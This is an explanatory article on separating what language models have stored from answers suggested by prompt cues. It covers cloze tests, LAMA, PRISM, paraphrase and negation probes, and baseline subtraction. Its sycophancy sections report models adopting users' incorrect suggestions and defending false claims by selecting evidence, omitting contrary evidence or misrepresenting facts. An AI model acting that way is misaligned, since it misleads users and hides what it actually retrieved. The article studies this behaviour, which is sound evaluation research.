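# Telling what a language model knows from what its prompt suggests

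## What it means for a model to know something, and how a prompt can supply the answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will usually continue the words "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". This is correct, since Lindgren, who wrote the Pippi Longstocking books, was born there. The model may have learned the fact from its training text, or it may have learned only a loose association between Swedish-sounding names and Sweden, in which case it would give the same answer for an Astrid Lindgren born in Chicago. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that studies which count only correct answers mix recall with guessing, and it introduces a dataset, PRISM, to separate the two.

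The difference matters whenever someone draws conclusions about a model from its answers. A developer who wants a model to be ignorant of a dangerous subject needs to tell whether it is ignorant or just guessed wrong. The difference also matters when judging whether a model lied, because a false answer can be a lie only if the model had a truer one available.

### Tokens, probabilities and prompts

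A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, an early model from Google, splits the surname Marais into "Mara" and "is". *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) describes a language model's task as "predicting the likelihood of tokens in a particular context". Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "Astrid Lindgren was born in", the token "Sweden" might get 0.8 and "Stockholm" 0.05, and the rest of the probability would be spread over thousands of other tokens. A chatbot writes by choosing a token from this distribution, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

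Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, because an answer often runs to several tokens and logarithms turn a product into a sum. In the notation of Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, the log-probability of an answer y, made up of tokens y₁ to y_L, after a text x is

log π(y | x) = Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.4, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22, or about −0.92. A log-probability closer to zero means the answer is more likely. Longer answers add more negative terms, so evaluators who compare answers of different lengths often divide the log-probability by the number of tokens.

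These probabilities depend on the model's weights and its prompt. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while people use the model. The prompt is everything the model receives at the time of use, including instructions, documents, earlier turns of a conversation and the question itself. In *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the term "parametric memory" for what the weights hold and "contextual memory" for what the model builds from its input. The output is a single list of probabilities that doesn't show what came from the weights and what came from the prompt.

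The kind of model being tested also matters. Developers first train a base model, which only continues text. Most then train it further, on sample replies and human ratings, into an instruction-tuned model that answers questions. An unfinished sentence works well for testing a base model, but an instruction-tuned model may complete it sensibly without stating the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore tested each fact twice, once with an unfinished passage and once with the same passage ending in a direct question.

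### Why no test item is free of cues

No test item can be stripped of every cue. A model only computes the probability of a token given some other text, and text that picks out a particular fact has to contain words connected with it. Even the generic wording of a question can suggest an answer. Saynova and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London", whoever Adam Doe is, because "London" so often follows "was born in" in the training text.

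The wording of a question may also determine which part of its knowledge a model uses. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that models often failed to show on one kind of task facts they had acquired on another, and that different sets of weights supported different tasks for the same fact. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, examined both models' answers and their internals. They tested 16 models on 76,766 variants of 4,411 factual and mathematical questions, which changed the phrasing, format, context or language but kept the same right answer. Some correct answers became wrong on other variants. For instance, one model's answer to a question about the television series *Zoey 101* changed from Nickelodeon to MTV.

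### A counterfactual definition

Evaluators cannot remove all cues, but they can ask whether the model would still give the same answer if a particular cue were absent or pointed the other way, and whether it would lose the answer if the fact had never been in training. Under this counterfactual definition, a model has stored a fact when training on the fact makes the right answer more likely than the cues alone would have made it. An answer that the cues would have produced anyway is a cue completion.

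For the prompt, the comparison is easy to run. If q is a question, c a cue and a an answer, the effect of the cue is

log π(a | c, q) − log π(a | q).

A cue that lifts an answer from a probability of 0.01 to 0.10 has an effect of about 2.3. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same logic to whole answers by asking each question alone, with a correct opinion from the user, and with an incorrect one. A model that is right only when the user is right has probably copied the user's answer. A model that is right alone but wrong after an incorrect suggestion is harder to classify, since it may have stored the fact and let the suggestion override it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) explains that an answer changes only when the suggestion's influence exceeds how firmly the model held the answer, so the rate of changed answers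 mixes the two. A correct answer that survives an incorrect suggestion is therefore good evidence that the model stored the fact, though a changed answer is only weak evidence that it didn't.

The training half is much more expensive. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the memorization of a training text x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S].

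Here S is a random part of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is the model's accuracy in predicting x token by token. The formula gives the average accuracy of models that saw the text minus that of models that did not. To estimate it, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three collections of text, using a random quarter of the documents for each model. An unusual news report in all capitals scored 0.65. A stock-market notice that followed a common template scored 0.04, since models could predict it from its many near-copies.

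That second score also shows where the formula stops being useful for facts. Lindgren's birthplace appears in a great many documents, so leaving out one of them would change almost nothing, even though the fact may be securely stored. A test of the fact has to leave out all of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for a whole subject, training models of 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, with and without text on hazardous biology. The models trained without that text scored at chance on test items that showed no answer options, but did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. These results separate what the weights store from what the prompt supplies about as clearly as any published work.

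Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and replaced the names of people, places and organisations throughout the training text with placeholders. Recall without a supporting passage fell to near chance, but when given a passage, the models answered questions slightly better than matched ordinary models. The result is weaker evidence about storage because the test questions also used placeholders, and "PERSON184" doesn't identify anyone a model could recall facts about.

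Only a few companies can retrain a frontier model without data about Lindgren. Changing the prompt is also difficult, because deleting the name removes the subject of the question. Evaluators have to test the model on other people whose names suggest the wrong country, then infer how it probably handled Lindgren. These tests show the model's general habit, but its answer of "Sweden" may still have come from both its training data about Lindgren and the name itself.

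### The kinds of cue

The table gives one example of each main kind of cue, with a version of the test that removes or reverses that cue. The Apple Watch and the two French actors come from *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019), and the Tokyo example comes from Liu and Chu. The other prompts are illustrations.

| Cue | Example | Answer it favours | Cue removed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
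| Shared letters | "The Apple Watch is produced by" | Apple | "The Walkman is produced by" |
| Stereotype of a name | "The native language of Jean Marais is" | French | The same sentence about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name |
| Format | Four options, of which one is longer and more careful | The long one | The options with the question hidden |
| Repeated word | "Paris is part of France. Which country is Tokyo in?" | France | The question alone |
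| Presupposition | "Which studies prove that vitamin C cures colds?" | A list of studies | "Does vitamin C cure colds?" |
| User's opinion | "I think Australia's capital is Sydney. What is it?" | Sydney | The question alone, or with "Canberra" as the opinion |
| Assigned role | "You are a physician in 1800. What causes malaria?" | Bad air | The question without the role |

When Poerner and colleagues asked BERT for the native languages of two French-speaking actors, it answered French for Jean Marais but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi. They compare BERT to a quiz contestant whose first answer seems impressive until the second shows that the contestant is guessing from the names.

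Format cues can be strong. In one multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%, compared with 25% for random choice. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) cites a similar finding by Turner and Kurzeja about TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On the test's original multiple-choice version, a small classifier that was not given the questions came close to the best published accuracy.

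Discarding the questions that one model can guess does not reliably stop another from guessing the rest. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 questions from the examination for Ukrainian appellate judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, could repeatedly answer from the options alone. On the remaining 8,128, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 still picked the right option 51.5% of the time with the question hidden. That score may well reflect stored knowledge of Ukrainian law, though not knowledge of the answer to the question. For example, one wrong option reads "various everyday transactions" where the Civil Code has "minor" instead of "various", and noticing this takes some acquaintance with the code.

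A cruder effect of the prompt is that a model tends to give higher probability to any token that has already appeared in it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) named this tendency contextual entrainment and reported it even for randomly chosen tokens.

When a prompt contains a presupposition or an opinion, the cue is a claim about the world. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) embedded about 13,000 claims in requests with five levels of strength, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, left 26 to 42% of the false claims unchallenged, and 37 to 70% at the highest level.

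*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how often models gave up their own answer for one that somebody else proposed. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a user's suggestion 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to a source it described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the figures rose to 98% and 27%. Half of the suggestions corrected real mistakes, so at least some of Opus 5's steadiness looks like a general reluctance to revise its answers rather than firmer knowledge. A good reader takes account of credible claims, and a cue in the prompt contaminates the result only when the purpose is to find out what the model's weights hold.

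A prompt that assigns a role is a different case. If a model is told to answer as a physician of 1800 and says that "bad air" causes malaria, it has done what the prompt required, and its answer is not evidence of what it has stored about malaria.

### Methods from research on people

Psychologists and linguists faced the same problem long before language models, and evaluators have borrowed three of their methods. In a cloze test, a reader fills in a word missing from a sentence or passage; "Astrid Lindgren was born in" is a cloze prompt with the gap at the end. In a priming experiment, one word changes how people respond to the next. For example, they recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor". In a common false-memory experiment, participants study a list such as bed, rest, dream, and many later report seeing "sleep", which was never on it.

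The analogy has one serious limit. Human participants must recall the list from memory after the experimenter takes it away, but a model given the list in its prompt can still use it when answering, because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues review evidence that models make poor use of material in the middle of long prompts. Even so, a model that wrongly reports "sleep" in this set-up has misread a text or followed an association, rather than misremembered in the human sense. The nearest equivalent of the study phase is training, which evaluators can seldom observe or control.

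### Stored, retrievable, believed, honestly reported

A test that only marks answers right or wrong can't distinguish between different causes of the same wrong answer. Suppose a model answers that Lindgren, who was born in Sweden, was born in Norway. The model may never have stored the correct country, or it may have stored it but failed to produce it for this wording. It may have stored Norway instead and give that answer consistently. Or it may have "Sweden" available but answer "Norway" because the user seems to want that.

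Calderon and colleagues use a stricter test for retrieval than for storage. They count a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it in more than half of its gradable responses to at least one of two prompts, both of which include the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact. They count it as known only if the model passes the same threshold on all four questions, which vary in phrasing and direction (from the band to the club where it first played, or the reverse). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% without intermediate reasoning. Psychologists similarly distinguish what is available in memory from what is accessible. The encoding test relies on a very strong cue, a passage of about a hundred words, so it is evidence of storage only to the extent that the passage does not give the answer away. Calderon and colleagues selected facts that they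 judged impossible to guess from the passage, but they did not compare the results with those of a model that lacked the facts.

Belief here means an answer that stays stable across irrelevant changes of prompt and guides the model's other answers and actions. The term implies nothing about consciousness. A belief can be false, and *KScope* (2025) classes a model that settles on a single incorrect answer as having consistent wrong knowledge. Stability alone is also a weak standard. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that Messi lives in Miami. They formalise one philosophical account in which a believer must also believe everything that follows from the belief and nothing that contradicts it, a condition no person meets. A more lenient account covers only relevant consequences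 and lets them hold with high probability, and an evaluator can test it. Much research has treated completing one cloze prompt correctly as knowing, but this satisfies neither account.

A model reports honestly when it says what it believes, so assessing its honesty requires some prior evidence of its beliefs. Shapira and colleagues looked for a gap between what models believe and what they say by telling them either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on correctness. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount either way, which is evidence against the idea that the models still believed the right answer and only pretended to agree. Sathyanathan and colleagues did find signs of such a gap. They read 240 responses in which two reasoning models had supported a false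 claim, along with the reasoning that preceded each one. In 43% of the cases, the models had selected supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. If contrary evidence appears in the reasoning but not in the reply, the model retrieved it and did not report it.

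## Fill-in-the-blank tests and the guesses they reward

Evaluators often test which facts a model has stored by giving it a sentence with a gap, known as a cloze prompt. The name comes from a 1953 paper by W. L. Taylor, who measured how readable a text was by deleting words mechanically and checking how many of them readers could restore. "Cloze" is derived from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to fill in the missing part of a familiar pattern, such as a broken circle. Matuschak's notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure" point out that Taylor contrasted his method with the ordinary sentence-completion test, in which an examiner chooses the blanks to check whether someone knows particular facts. The cloze prompts given to language models are really sentence-completion tests of this kind. *Getting Closure on Cloze* (McKamey, 2014) reports that researchers disagree about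 which skills a blank measures even in human readers.

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, use blanks to measure how strongly people expect a word. They show people a sentence without its last word, and the share who supply a given word is that word's cloze probability. In *Relationships between alpha oscillations during speech preparation and the listener N400 ERP*, speakers ended "I took my dog for a" with "walk" in 14 of 15 trials, a cloze probability of 0.933. Frade, Santi and Raposo (2023), in *Filling the gap*, collected at least 28 valid endings for each of 268 unfinished Portuguese sentences. The most popular ending had an average cloze probability of 0.60, ranging from 0.13 to 1 across sentences.

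Cloze probability measures how predictable a word is, not whether anyone knows a fact. People can complete "I took my dog for a" with "walk" without knowing anything about the speaker's dog. Few people would know that the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence, and many of those who completed "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in" with "Florence" would be guessing from the Italian name. A language model's next-token probability is closely related to cloze probability and has the same ambiguity.

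Researchers who study human reading often use cloze norms to remove predictable words. Before the main experiment in *Lexical Context Effects During Reading*, 50 other people tried to guess each target word from the text before it, and the researchers replaced any word that more than 20% of them guessed. The first large test of factual knowledge in language models had no comparable screening.

### How LAMA turned facts into blanks

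That test was LAMA, short for "language model analysis", which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* They started from facts written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For each relation in their two encyclopedic collections, they wrote one template, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. The largest collection had 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, and covered 41 relations. Others covered births and deaths and common sense, and one contained 305 reworded quiz-style questions.

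The model then ranked about 21,000 candidate tokens for the blank. Petroni and colleagues used only tokens shared by all the models they tested, and every answer had to be a single token. They scored each answer 1 if the right token ranked first and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores within each relation and across relations. Under their definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill the blank in a sentence that expresses that fact.

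BERT-large, the bigger of the two BERT models, got 32.3% of the Wikidata facts right. A system that extracted facts from text scored 33.8%, although Petroni and colleagues had helped it match names and given it sentences that stated the facts. They concluded that language models "might become a viable alternative to traditional knowledge bases".

BERT-large averaged 32.3%, but always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. The gap varies greatly with the kind of relation. Where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with countries and capitals, BERT-large scored 74.5% and the constant answer 1.8%. For relations with several right answers, such as which countries share a border, BERT-large scored 24.3% and the constant answer 22.0%. The average therefore combines relations where the model plainly used the subject with others where it did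 barely better than a guess that ignored the subject.

Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might have learned which words occur together without understanding the sentences. They found that BERT did better when its training text mentioned a fact's object often, but not when the text mentioned the subject often. If the model had mainly been recalling facts about each subject, one would expect more text about the subject to help.

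They nevertheless described the scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, since a better-worded template might recover more facts. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, made the same argument and raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% by searching for better prompts. The argument is right that a clumsy template can miss facts the model knows, but it overlooks correct guesses, which raise the score, so a LAMA score can be too low or too high.

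### Guesses from names, templates and training sets

The example of the quiz contestant who guesses languages from actors' names comes from the first detailed criticism of LAMA, by Poerner and colleagues. To measure how much such guessing contributed, they deleted questions in two steps. They first removed every question whose answer appeared in the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat", which eliminated 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. For questions about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth or death, they then prompted BERT for associations with each part of the name, using sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language". They deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three for either the first name or the surname.

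BERT-base, the smaller model, fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. The difficulty of the remaining questions probably doesn't explain much of the fall, because when Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a vector that represented the person or thing without spelling out the name, the model's score barely moved, from 29.1% to 28.2%. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists six later models built to hold more facts, which also lost between 6 and 9 percentage points on the Wikidata questions under the same filters.

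Filtering also removes questions about facts that the model may have stored. Many people with French names do speak French, and a model can learn this about a particular person. The 20.2% score covers only questions where a correct answer is better evidence of knowledge, so it does not estimate the share of all LAMA facts that BERT knew.

A template can also favour an answer whatever name goes into it. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second set of questions, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as LAMA but with every answer to a relation equally common. The five most common answers to a relation covered 48% of its questions on average in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large's five most frequent answers made up 58% of its output on LAMA and still made up 52% on WIKI-UNI, where its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

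Cao and colleagues then also hid the subject, leaving only a blank, "was born in" and another blank. For more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT's answers had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution it produced when the prompts included the subjects. They concluded that BERT's answers were mostly guesses based on the template, with moderate help from the subject.

That conclusion seems too strong for the accuracy figures. The best constant answer would have scored 22.0% on LAMA but only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI. BERT's lead over it was about 8 points on LAMA and about 15 points on WIKI-UNI, so BERT must have been using the subjects. The experiment doesn't separate using a subject's name from recalling a fact about the person, but it does show that a model could get a large part of the original LAMA score while ignoring the subject.

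The same problem affects the search for better prompts. For the relation between people and their places of work, the template "x used to work in y" scored 11%, while "x was born in y" scored 40%. The second template has the wrong meaning, but the answers it favours happened to match the common ones in LAMA. Across three families of prompts, Cao and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when the answers a prompt favoured on its own were closer to the distribution of right answers. Giving BERT a solved example first, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", helped it choose the right type of answer, such as a place, but not the right answer of that type.

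In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) asked whether trained prompts can themselves contain answers. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, searched for any string of tokens that produced right answers on a training set of up to 1,000 facts per relation. For citizenship, it found a string containing "badminton pieces internationally representing". Their own method, OptiPrompt, adjusts the numerical vectors that the model receives in place of real tokens. None of the training facts appeared in LAMA, and learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help predict where John Donne was born.

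Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption with several controls, two of which used no language model. A program that always gave the most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3% on LAMA. A simple word-counting classifier, which learned for instance that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, scored 24.6%. They then trained prompts for a copy of BERT whose weights they had set at random, so it could not have stored any facts. AutoPrompt's prompts produced no correct answers, but OptiPrompt's still produced some, mostly by making the network repeat the most common answer.

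Finally, they divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if at least one of three models could predict it. These were the word-counting classifier, a BERT model trained on the same facts after all its weights had been randomised, and a BERT model trained on them after only its token vectors had been randomised.

| Prompts for BERT-base | Easy facts | Hard facts | All facts |
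|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand for LAMA | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Mined and paraphrased by Jiang and colleagues | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompts by 27 points on the easy facts but only 2 on the hard ones, so most of its apparent success probably came from patterns in the training facts. OptiPrompt gained nearly 9 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that a prompt can bring out more of what BERT had stored. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is incomplete, because a fact counts as "hard" if three particular models failed to predict it, and a more capable model might find other patterns.

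### Adding "not" to the sentence

Another way to test what lies behind a correct answer is to change the sentence's meaning but keep nearly all its words. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" or a similar word into LAMA's sentences and compared the answers with the originals. A model that understood the sentences should complete "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" differently. BERT-large completed both with "fly", with probabilities of about 0.61 for the first and 0.74 for the second (log-probabilities of −0.5 and −0.3). Kassner and Schütze also put misleading words before the blank, which often changed BERT's answers.

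Kassner and Schütze used two measures. The rank correlation compares how the model ranked all the candidate words for the two sentences, and equals 1 if the rankings were identical. The overlap is the share of cases in which the top answer stayed the same. The table gives both for three of the five models they tested, all from 2018 or 2019.

| Facts | Transformer-XL | ELMo 5.5B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
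| Birthplaces | 0.928; 47.1% | 0.960; 22.9% | 0.883; 20.1% |
| Wikidata, one-to-one relations | 0.897; 88.7% | 0.930; 56.5% | 0.472; 22.7% |
| Wikidata, many-to-one relations | 0.906; 46.6% | 0.963; 89.4% | 0.848; 45.0% |
| Wikidata, many-to-many relations | 0.924; 44.2% | 0.962; 80.5% | 0.889; 54.2% |
| Common sense | 0.911; 32.0% | 0.962; 53.5% | 0.886; 31.3% |
| Reworded questions | 0.918; 46.9% | 0.964; 53.1% | 0.865; 41.9% |

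High correlations could arise because any sentence ending in "born in" is normally completed with a place. To check this, Kassner and Schütze compared pairs of ordinary sentences with the same template and different subjects, such as Einstein and Newton. These correlations were generally significantly lower, so changing the subject altered BERT-large's ranking more than reversing the meaning did. The exceptions were the one-to-one relations and dates of birth.

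These results show that the models handled "not" badly, but they are weaker evidence about what the models had stored. A model could have learned that Anatoly Alexine was born in Moscow and still answer "Moscow" after "was not born in", because it retrieved the link between the person and the city and ignored the negation. Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It memorised about 90% of the sentences it saw but got only about 20% of new ones right. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled all the new ones correctly. BERT could therefore learn negation when its training rewarded it. The figures for these early models should not be applied to today's instruction-tuned ones.

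### Agreement across paraphrases

The opposite test changes the wording but keeps the meaning, since a model that has stored a fact should give the same answer both times. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel for this purpose, a collection of 328 templates for 38 relations. Templates for the same relation produce prompts such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". The researchers took some templates from LAMA and from Jiang and colleagues' collection, found others in Wikipedia sentences, wrote more themselves and had experts correct the result.

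For a fact with n templates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of templates, and consistency is the share of those pairs on which the model gives the same answer:

consistency = (number of agreeing pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Five templates make ten pairs. If a model answers "NBC" to four of the templates and "ABC" to the fifth, six of the ten pairs agree, so its consistency for that fact is 60%. Elazar and colleagues averaged this over facts and then over relations, using only relations in which each subject has a single right answer. They also let the model choose only among the answers that occurred for the relation being tested, which made agreement easier.

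BERT-large had a consistency of 61.1%. It was right on LAMA's original template for 48.1% of facts, but right on every template for only 29.5%. The single-template score therefore included many facts that BERT got wrong on at least one other template.

If a model's answers differ between paraphrases, that is fairly good evidence that it knows the fact only weakly, or at least cannot reliably retrieve it. Agreement is much harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues included a program that always gave the most common answer for a relation, and it was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. They also looked at facts that BERT-large got wrong on every template, where it could not have been reporting a correctly stored fact. Its answers there still agreed on 48.1% of pairs, compared with 65.2% for facts that it got right at least once. The two groups differ, but they overlap too much for consistency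 alone to identify stored knowledge.

A guess based on a stereotype can be as consistent across rewordings as an answer based on a fact. If a Swedish-sounding name makes "Sweden" likely after "was born in", it will probably do the same after "is originally from" and "originated from", because the name is unchanged. Rewording therefore helps detect answers that depend on a particular template, but not guesses based on the name.

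Researchers still use paraphrase tests on current models. Shi and colleagues (2026) used variants of factual and mathematical questions, and Calderon and colleagues (2026) asked four questions about each fact. Both studies tested far more capable models than BERT, but the same limit applies wherever the stereotype and the fact give the same answer.

### PRISM: sorting answers by how the model reached them

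PRISM, the dataset that introduced the Lindgren example, combines paraphrases with tests for cues. Saynova and colleagues built it so that researchers studying models' internals, for instance by causal tracing, could work with answers of a single kind. They made separate versions for OpenAI's GPT-2 XL and two of Meta's Llama 2 models, because a name that leads one model to guess a country may not have the same effect on another.

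They sort answers with three criteria. The model must be completing a fact, so "the" or "a" after "was born in" doesn't count. The answer must be confident, which they define as appearing among the model's top three answers for at least five paraphrases from ParaRel. And it must not rest on a heuristic, a rule of thumb that links surface features of the prompt to an answer. The combinations give four scenarios, shown here for GPT-2 XL.

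| Scenario | How Saynova and colleagues found examples | Example and model's answer | Prompts with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences cut off where no name or number follows | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Little-known real subjects; answer in the top three for only one paraphrase | "Joseph Clay was originally from": Ohio | 3,282 |
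| Heuristics recall | Invented subjects; at least five paraphrases and one detected type of cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": Japan | 8,352 |
| Exact fact recall | Well-known real subjects; at least five paraphrases, correct answer and no detected cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore | 1,322 |

The invented subjects are the most useful part of the design. Saynova and colleagues generated names of people, towns, bands and companies and checked that none matched an entry in Wikidata. The model should never have learned anything about them, so a confident answer must come from cues. All 8,352 cases in the table met the paraphrase criterion, which is direct evidence that agreement across paraphrases does not establish recall. The two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, produced 8,414 and 9,224 such cases, so the larger models had the problem too.

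For real subjects, Saynova and colleagues could not know what the training text contained, so they used popularity as a substitute. They treated a fact as likely to have been memorised if its subject's Wikipedia page-view figure for 2019 was above 1,000, because other researchers had found that models answer better about popular subjects. They then applied three filters to find cues:

- The answer appears within the subject's name.
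- The answer is among the model's top ten when it is asked in which city or country the name is common.
- The answer is among the top ten when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject.

Only 191 facts in GPT-2 XL's version passed all the tests for exact recall. Each fact appears in several paraphrases, which together make up the 1,322 prompts in the table.

Some details of the procedure are open to question. The number of paraphrases varies by relation, so the threshold of five is stricter for some facts than for others. A birthplace must be in the top three answers for all five of its paraphrases, while a work's country of origin must be there for only five of 16. Popularity is also an indirect measure, since a widely read page may be about someone whose birthplace hardly anyone writes about.

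The filters miss cues too. In 1,771 further cases, GPT-2 XL answered confidently about invented subjects although no filter had detected a cue. It linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, perhaps because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The Thomas Ong example may have a similar weakness, since Ong is a common surname in Singapore. The filters can also exclude recalled facts. The name filter would probably exclude Lindgren even if the model had stored Lindgren's birthplace. PRISM provides cleaner examples of recall and guessing, but Saynova and colleagues do not offer it as a way to classify every answer.

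Saynova and colleagues also used the filters to audit CounterFact, a dataset used in much of the research into how models store facts. Researchers had treated the 1,209 items that GPT-2 XL answered correctly as cases of recall. They found 510 that may rest on heuristics. In 335 of these the template suggested the answer, in 155 the name did, and in 20 both did. One prompt ended "professionally plays the sport of ice", after which "hockey" is the obvious word whoever the player is. They judged 365 items unlikely to have been memorised because the subjects were too obscure, and 172 items were in both groups. About 478, or 40% of the total, remained as possible cases of exact recall. Some of those could still be lucky guesses, because CounterFact has only one prompt per fact and the paraphrase test needs several.

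### Subtracting the baseline

Filters make a yes-or-no decision about each question, whereas a model's answer can owe something to the name and something to a stored fact. One way to separate these contributions is to measure how likely the answer was without the relevant information and subtract that baseline. The usual formula is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which for a prompt x and an answer y is

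PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y)] = log P(y | x) − log P(y).

It is positive if the prompt makes the answer more likely than it was already, and zero if the prompt makes no difference.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to multiple-choice tests to keep good answers from losing because their wording is rare, an aim that had little to do with separating knowledge from guessing. Asked what to use to submerge oneself in water, a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub". If "bathtub" isn't listed and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", that rarer phrase can lose to a worse but more common one such as "puddle". Dividing each option's probability by how likely the option was to begin with corrects for this.

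Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's estimate of an answer's probability with no context varied widely, so they measured the baseline after a short piece of text from the same kind of task. For "The bar closed because", the baseline text is just "because". Correcting for this baseline raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school-level science questions. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the correction lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while dividing the log-probability by the answer's length gave 77.2%. Holtzman and colleagues report three datasets on which their method did worse than others. A baseline is therefore useful only when it removes something irrelevant to the question, and the baseline text determines what is removed.

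For stored facts, a suitable baseline keeps the template and changes the subject. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.80 after "Astrid Lindgren was born in", 0.60 when an invented Swedish-sounding name replaces Lindgren's, and 0.02 when the name suggests no particular country. The total gain over the neutral name splits into two parts:

log(0.80 / 0.02) = log(0.60 / 0.02) + log(0.80 / 0.60)

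3.69 = 3.40 + 0.29.

The name accounts for 3.40 of the gain, and whatever is specific to Lindgren accounts for 0.29. On these numbers, over nine-tenths of the gain would have occurred for someone the model had never encountered. The counterfactual definition of stored knowledge requires retraining the model without any text about Lindgren, and using an invented name is an easier substitute.

The small gain for Lindgren may understate how well this model has learned where Lindgren was born, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Once the name has raised "Sweden" to 0.60, a stored fact can add at most log(1 / 0.60), or 0.51. Comparing odds avoids this ceiling. The odds are 1.5 to 1 for the invented name and 4 to 1 for Lindgren, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.98. Choosing facts that the name does not predict is a better remedy. If the baseline for the right answer is 0.02, as it might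 be for a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, a stored fact can add up to 3.91, which makes recall much easier to detect.

The result also depends on which name the evaluator invents. If the invented name sounds less Swedish than "Astrid Lindgren", part of the 0.29 comes from the stereotype. An evaluator can reduce this error by using many invented names and checking whether Lindgren's probability lies outside their range. If the probability of "Sweden" varied from 0.40 to 0.85 across equally Swedish-sounding names, 0.80 for Lindgren would be unremarkable.

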